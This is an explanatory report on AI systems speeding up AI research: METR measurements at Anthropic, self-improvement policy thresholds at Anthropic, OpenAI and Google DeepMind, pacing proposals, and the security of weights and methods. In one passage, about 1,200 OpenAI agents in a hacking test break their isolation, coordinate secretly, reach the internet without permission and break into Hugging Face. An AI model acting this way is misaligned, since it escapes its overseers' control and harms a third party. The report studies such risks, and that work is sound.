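Another experiment left more of the thinking to the AI. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but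 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. Its staff collected 129 moments from real sessions, recorded between January and March 2026, in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whose idea was better, the researcher's or the model's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, had the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time. With so few cases, chance could move either figure by about eight percentage points.

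Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers' choices left room for improvement, so the test does not show that the model has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. A model like this is useful for a second opinion, but a laboratory that always followed its advice would discard many good decisions.

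METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, cover a wider range of work. METR measures a task's length by timing programmers it hires to do it. In one task, described by Understanding AI, a person takes about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

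In January 2026, METR went from 14 to 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is still a small sample for judging the strongest models. A 50% success rate is also too low for unsupervised research. METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always much shorter.

Models remain weaker at debugging. GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, though Chan and colleagues note that experienced researchers need hours or days to complete them. Cunningham and colleagues found in the documentation for earlier models that those models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. One likely reason is that an optimisation problem supplies a number to improve, while a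 failed training run may give no clue about which of its many settings caused the failure.

The other large gap is in choosing what to work on. Anthropic argues that this may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a system that is bad at choosing problems could still do most of the work, as long as a few people kept choosing good ones for it. But the value of any copy would then depend partly on whether its holder had people who could do that.

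### How much faster the research goes

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. An earlier Anthropic survey had found a gain of 50%. By October, employees using the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

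These answers are probably too high, because respondents have to imagine how long months of work would have taken without a tool they now use all day. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. METR (2026) had already concluded, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential 2025 experiment in which AI made experienced programmers slower.

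Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not give the speed-up of the whole company, since researchers also wait for compute, experiments and each other. Estimates of how much more productive individuals must be to double a company's overall progress differ widely. Anthropic had estimated that it would need a roughly 40-fold gain, about ten times what it observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about five-fold would be enough, and thinks that another group's model implies about eight-fold.

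METR made the most independent measurement of the overall pace. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold plausible. The speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

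METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with much uncertainty. If that figure is right, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Globaia, METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Webull. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from that month understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

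If employees were 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubled, most of the individual gain did not carry over into overall progress. The true individual gain was probably less than 12-fold, though, which would bring the result closer to Greenblatt's conversion than to Anthropic's. Doubling overall progress had evidently not required anything close to a 40-fold individual gain.

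Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, a few pages of explanation could help a rival considerably, even if the rival never stole any weights.

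METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". A thief who copied Anthropic's best model in October 2026 would therefore have obtained a very good research assistant, but would still have needed researchers to work with it.

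### Nine per cent against fifteen

Whether AI improvement sustains itself depends on how much each gain in ability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated this in September 2026, using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and the industry's best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

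Their condition is the product of three terms described earlier, which must exceed 1:

return to research × increase in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research, r, is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The figure for effort is based on growth in staff and computing chips. It leaves out the growing amount of compute that companies use to run AI researchers, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of the budget this takes.

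The third term is the number of points the index rises, across existing models, when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. It is about 6.5, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect. That assumption would be wrong if some algorithms improve efficiency only in very large training runs, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

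The middle term is the one that nobody has measured, so they work out how large it must be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each additional point must raise research effort by at least about 17%, which is 0.15 in the formula's logarithmic terms. At that rate, research effort doubles every 4.5 points. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then also doubles research effort, which is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling when r is 1.

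The estimate of the actual value starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when no study had conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI quadrupled research productivity over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), so productivity doubled every eight points. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

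The comparison is sensitive to r. The next table keeps research effort growing threefold a year and uses the estimates of algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | No |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 19% | No |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | No |
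| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | Yes |

If the highest estimate is right, AI research may already have passed the threshold. But research effort has probably been growing more than threefold a year now that companies run so many agents, which lowers r. If effort grows fivefold a year while efficiency grows threefold, r is about 0.68 and each point must add about 23%.

### Why fourfold is probably too high

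Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. One reason is that people misjudge their own productivity. Another is that the survey measured what employees produce, while the condition concerns all research effort, including experiments. In one estimate they cite, salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If human labour also has a weight of one third in research, quadrupling it raises research effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Spread over 16 points, that is 3% per point.

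The calculation also combines figures from two models. The fourfold figure comes from people using Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is lower.

METR's measurement gives a similarly low average. Each point added about 3% if AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, that speedup built up over at least 16 points, and progress speeds up in proportion to research effort. The figure is nearer 6% if half of all progress comes from more compute, which AI research does not speed up directly.

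Cunningham and colleagues describe another method that doesn't require a survey. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI models reflects how much they contribute. Multiplying that share by the value of one more index point, measured in extra copies of the same model, gives an estimate of the feedback. Studies from 2023 imply that a point is worth the same as running 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, the feedback would reach the threshold once running AI models took about half of the research budget, while at 15% it would fall slightly short even if they took all of it.

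The true share was probably far below half, but it was growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. The studies behind the 15% to 30% range are also old and used different tasks from today's.

### Why the recent rate may be higher

These figures are averages, but the condition depends on how much the next point adds to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose AI added nothing to productivity over the first eight of the 16 points and quadrupled it over the last eight. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

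The October polls at Anthropic suggest a rise of this kind. Employees reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, up from about six times when they used Mythos 5. If fewer than 4.5 points separated Mythos 5 from the newer model, the reported gain per point was above the threshold. At the industry's recent pace, a gain of 4.5 points takes just under four months, and at twice that pace it takes about two. The polls are therefore compatible with feedback above or below the threshold. But METR regarded them as very weak evidence, because employees answered quickly and individual output is different from the company's output.

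Gains concentrated in easy tasks may also fade. Cunningham and colleagues list quickly diminishing returns to autonomous optimisation among the best arguments against an acceleration. For example, a model that makes 50 improvements to the training code in its first week may find only five in its second.

### Why fast progress is not enough

METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled does not show that the threshold has been crossed. A self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without growth in staff or hardware, and AI companies have been adding both every year. The pace can also double once and then stay constant. If AI raises a company's progress from 14 points a year to 28, the acceleration is self-sustaining only if those 28 points make progress faster still the following year with the same staff and hardware.

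AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best index score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, long before agents did much research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. People invented those methods, and a similar invention in late 2025 could account for part of the speed-up METR measured, as METR acknowledges.

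Benchmark scores also lag behind the feedback, because a new model's score reflects research that people and older models did before it existed. When Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, Anthropic attributed the jump to human research rather than AI, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Any contribution Mythos Preview made to research could affect only later models' scores. A company might therefore pass the threshold several months before its benchmark scores showed it.

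### Data that would settle it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. About half concern whether people can still oversee the research, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage an experiment and how many faulty AI results escape human review. Several of the others are directly relevant to the threshold.

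| Measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, year by year | Whether algorithms are improving faster | Companies may have to run new tests |
| Share of research spending that goes to compute | Whether AI is replacing human labour | Experiments use compute too |
| Division of compute between experiments, training and running AI researchers | How much AI contributes, and whether experiments are a bottleneck | Companies consider it sensitive |
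| Number of researchers and how they spend their time | Which tasks people still do | Time tracking intrudes on privacy |
| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Recruiting skilled participants is expensive |

No single measure is enough to show how far AI research has been automated. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute, AI may be replacing its researchers, or the company may only have bought more chips for training. Faster gains in efficiency would be stronger evidence of automation if staff and hardware had stayed the same, or if analysts could subtract the effect of their growth. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, because much of the automation could be invisible to outsiders.

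The most direct test would measure the missing middle term, which is how much more research teams get done with a better model. A company could randomly assign research teams to two of its models that are, say, five points apart, and give every team the same compute. If r is 1, the feedback is strong enough when teams with the better model get a little over twice as much research done. Cunningham and colleagues call for randomised trials like this. However, a short trial would mostly capture small improvements and might miss rare ideas whose value takes a year to show.

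They also ask companies to publish how much training compute their recent models used. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of a new model's ability came from better algorithms. Their own estimate of efficiency growth comes from a 2024 study, so it predates nearly all the automation they want to assess.

### Forecasts

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to "autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Both dates are for automating AI research, which might not accelerate progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

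In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) an 8% chance, that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. Little more than a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was already about twice as fast as before, and could not rule out threefold. The forecasts now look low, although the two measures differ and the later estimate covers only one company. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

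Some forecasts extend the trend in time horizons. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The result depends heavily on how fast the time horizon doubles. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, a doubling every four months gives about 1,450 hours by June 2028, or nearly nine months of full-time work. A doubling every three months gives more than three years of work, while the older pace of one doubling every seven months gives only about five weeks. Even the longest horizon would not guarantee automated research, because METR's tasks have clear goals, unlike many research projects.

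Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates might be wrong or that progress might meet a bottleneck. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during its 11 weeks at Anthropic.

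## The self-improvement thresholds that AI companies have set

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy threshold for automated AI research. A policy threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company has said that it, or the whole industry, should have stronger protections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set at least one for AI research. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can change them, and Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

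### Protection before ability

A model that can do AI research is worth more to a thief, and a company can't take back a stolen copy. The protection therefore has to be in place before the model gains that ability. If the company waits until a test reveals the ability, and strengthening security takes a year, its most valuable model will have only the old protection during that year.

Anthropic has not always considered theft a major part of the risk from AI that can do AI research. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. One reason it gave was that the main danger at the lower of its two AI research thresholds was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

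Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is much stricter on paper. Anthropic now recommends that any developer whose models can automate research protect the weights even from attackers backed by top-tier states. It thinks this would probably take security of roughly SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It also recommends that even employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, be unable to misuse the model.

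As an exception, developers that belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This exception makes sense only if the security is meant for safety, because a careful rival that stole the weights could still take away the developer's lead.

### What counts as automated research

Anthropic considers its policy threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that it observes or expects AI progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. In this second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to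 lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate.

Anthropic has revised its policy threshold for AI research several times since adopting it in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

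The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI progress would have fallen to half its usual pace but AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools double the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without them, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

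That exclusion is sensible if the aim is to predict an intelligence explosion, but it makes the policy threshold a worse guide to what a stolen copy is worth. A model that doubles the developer's progress could do much the same for a thief with similar resources, whether or not the developer's overall trend is accelerating. The cost limit has the same problem, because a government that cannot hire top researchers at any price might be willing to pay twenty times what they cost Anthropic for a model that does their work.

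### What happens when a company crosses it

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version still made safeguards a condition of deploying or even storing a model.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's argument that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's fuller argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The worry is reasonable, but any company that wanted to keep going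 could make the same argument.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone. SL4 security is one of the industry recommendations. The plans for automated research include ambitious projects to find new defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, complete logs of critical development work, and better internal testing of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the testing goal for the filters that block help with biological weapons in October 2026.

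Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has a model above the policy threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, so Anthropic must match them. The first situation may rarely arise, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

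The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Outsiders must review the assessment if it covers a model above the policy threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request an outside review in other cases.

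### From "well below" to "uncertain"

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the older, lower policy threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. That spring METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on automated research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

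Anthropic's judgments over the summer were more confident. In June it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below the company's engineers and improving at the expected rate, and METR's outside tests were consistent with that. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and not close to replacing its staff, and it reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, was a much closer case. It solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research, but was not certain. Anthropic decided that the model had not met the policy threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner 2026).

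The doubt was mainly about the second case, the doubling of progress. Anthropic's central estimate was that progress had become 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits of the trend gave a result of 2 or more. Thezvi argues that the company therefore could not confidently rule out a doubling, and should have treated the model as having met the policy threshold.

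Whether that is right depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the rules Anthropic adopted in October 2024, it had to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a policy threshold. An estimate of 1.88 against a limit of 2 would hardly have qualified. Under the 2026 wording, the policy threshold is met only when Anthropic determines that it is, so the company can decide that an estimate just below 2 does not meet it. The newer rule is riskier for security because a model with a one-in-three chance of being over the threshold is already an attractive target for theft.

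Thezvi also thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under the limit, because an earlier version that METR tested was better at AI research. That difference is weak evidence of that motive, because companies change many things between an early version of a model and its release.

The next day Anthropic announced the opposite result for the company as a whole. It had recently warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy threshold, but said that no current model had done so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

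The practical effect of this ruling is unclear. The requirement for outside review applies automatically when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is above the threshold. If only future models are above it, the requirement, read literally, does not yet apply to any model that somebody could steal today.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI defined two levels, High and Critical, in the April 2025 version of its framework. Google DeepMind also has two in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The table shows the security each company links to its levels.

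| Company and level | Policy threshold for AI research | Linked security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI-driven progress doubles | About SL4, as a recommendation |
| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's own High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Not yet specified |
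| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made progress substantially faster than in the past | About SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google at comparable cost | About SL4 |

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards are needed, and the company's leadership decides. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Until it does, the framework requires it to halt development of any model that reaches the Critical level of self-improvement.

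The speed test for Critical would probably come too late to protect the weights. It requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, for example four weeks, sustained for "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have produced about three generations, all of them available to steal, before it could confirm that the speed was sustained. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI does not define how such an agent would differ from existing models that are superhuman at narrow tasks.

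The post also objects that OpenAI judges its own results. Its documentation for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology, for hacking and for whether models hide their abilities, but none for self-improvement. Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

OpenAI's most prominent rulings in the summer of 2026 were about hacking. Chan and colleagues recount that in July, roughly 1,200 of its agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI rated its newest model High at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical,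 OpenAI had to explain how its policy threshold worked, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI also said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next frontier model. Acting when OpenAI cannot rule out an ability is more cautious than waiting to confirm that ability, and the same rule would make sense for self-improvement.

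### Where the tests fall short

The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any decision about release. Companies also use new models for research before selling them, so a model's value to a thief may peak before the public knows about it. When Anthropic published its ruling on Mythos 5.2, it already had a stronger internal model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company had finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026.

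Anthropic's policy covers internal models, but the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At the pace of that summer and autumn, the next model might be nearly finished by then.

Another weakness is that the tests compare a model with the developer's staff or measure the developer's rate of progress. A model that falls short on those measures might still help a rival more if that rival has a better research system, as Burtsev's argument implies, or much worse models. Anthropic's doubling test has the advantage of covering more than a single model, but as a result it doesn't identify which set of weights needs the extra protection.

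The tests are also becoming too easy. Mythos 5.2 came close to the maximum score on a long research task of which earlier models had solved between half and three quarters. Once a model gets almost everything right, the test can no longer show how much better the next one is. Companies then have to rely on staff surveys, which are unreliable, or on the pace of progress, which they can measure only after the fact. Anthropic told investors that it had sometimes failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

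### Slowing the loop

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that would apply before anyone could confirm an explosion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out Anthropic's version, under which new frontier models would have to wait before they could help to improve future ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, which it may extend later (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The company also raised the security standard it requires before training its next model, and postponed that training from November to January.

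Burtsev's formula gives a rough idea of how much waiting could slow the growth of an advantage. Suppose R_AI is 1.2 and an improvement normally takes 30 days to increase research ability. An advantage can then grow at most about ninefold a year. Adding a 14-day wait would reduce this to about 4.5-fold, and adding a 60-day wait to about twofold. The effect would be smaller if researchers used the previous model to prepare the next one during the wait.

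A thief would ignore the waiting period, however, and could use a stolen copy for research during those two weeks while the original was not allowed to do any. A long wait therefore makes security more important, at least against a thief with enough hardware for that research.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

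Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave two successive pieces probabilities of ½ and ⅛ would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and unlike an exam with a fixed number of questions, it can still show improvement after a model has passed every test that people know how to write.

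Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is especially serious for self-improvement. A model that practises optimising code can get much better at it without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep training its model in the narrow skills that speed up AI research, and the model's score would barely change. The company could also easily game the test by making the model slightly worse at the kind of text used in it, without making the model less useful for research. Perplexity might still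 work as one measure among several, if an agreement also limited reinforcement learning or the use of models in research.

### Legal duties on internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use and the security of unreleased weights. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

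California lets companies choose their own policy thresholds. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that one critic, Nathan Calvin, says this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Chan and colleagues think existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify what companies have to measure. Under SB 53's definition, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer whose AI research model was stolen might not have to tell the state under that provision.

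## What can leak and how well it is guarded

Anthropic recommends that if a model can automate AI research, its developer should protect it even from the best-resourced states, but in late 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had security that strong. Besides stealing the weights, a rival can learn the methods behind a model, train its own model on the original's answers, or use the original without permission while it stays on the developer's machines.

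| What leaks | What the new holder gets | What the holder still lacks | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished model, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring | Hardware to run it, and most of the methods for training a successor | No |
| Methods and know-how | A cheaper way to train comparable models | The trained model, the data and the training compute | No |
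| Outputs in bulk | Training material that passes on part of the model's ability | Any ability the answers don't show | Only further collection |
| Use of the model | The model's work, for as long as access lasts | A copy | Yes |

### Weights and methods

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on weights because a thief who has them doesn't need the compute, data and research that went into the model. The thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

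RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and less than half a cent for running a model on a thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

The weights of leading models take up terabytes, which gives a developer a chance to notice or slow down an unauthorised copy. RAND recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A two-terabyte model that crosses a one-gigabit connection in four and a half hours would need about six months at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for a research team but far too few for a service with millions of customers. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective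 and very disruptive.

Such a limit does not protect ideas. A page of notes would pass through the slow connection in a fraction of a second, and an employee can take an idea home without using the connection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The paper lists 44 ways to obtain them, compared with 38 for weights in the earlier work. The experts consulted thought that approaches through people were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. An employee can also leak a method unintentionally by talking too freely at a conference.

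Stolen methods can save a rival a great deal of compute. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Aschenbrenner estimates that a leading company's secrets may be as useful as a cluster ten times larger, which at that pace equals a little over two years of algorithmic progress. A rival that has already discovered half of those methods would gain less. Stolen weights also reveal some of the methods used to create them.

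The main defence for know-how is compartmentalisation, which means letting employees know only what their own work requires. If each person who knows a method has a 0.1% chance of giving it away in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 3% when 30 people know it and about 95% when 3,000 do.

OpenAI had adopted a form of this by July 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Employees could work only on projects they were cleared for. Those developing o1, an early reasoning model, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. In China, DeepSeek reportedly went further and made employees hand over their passports.

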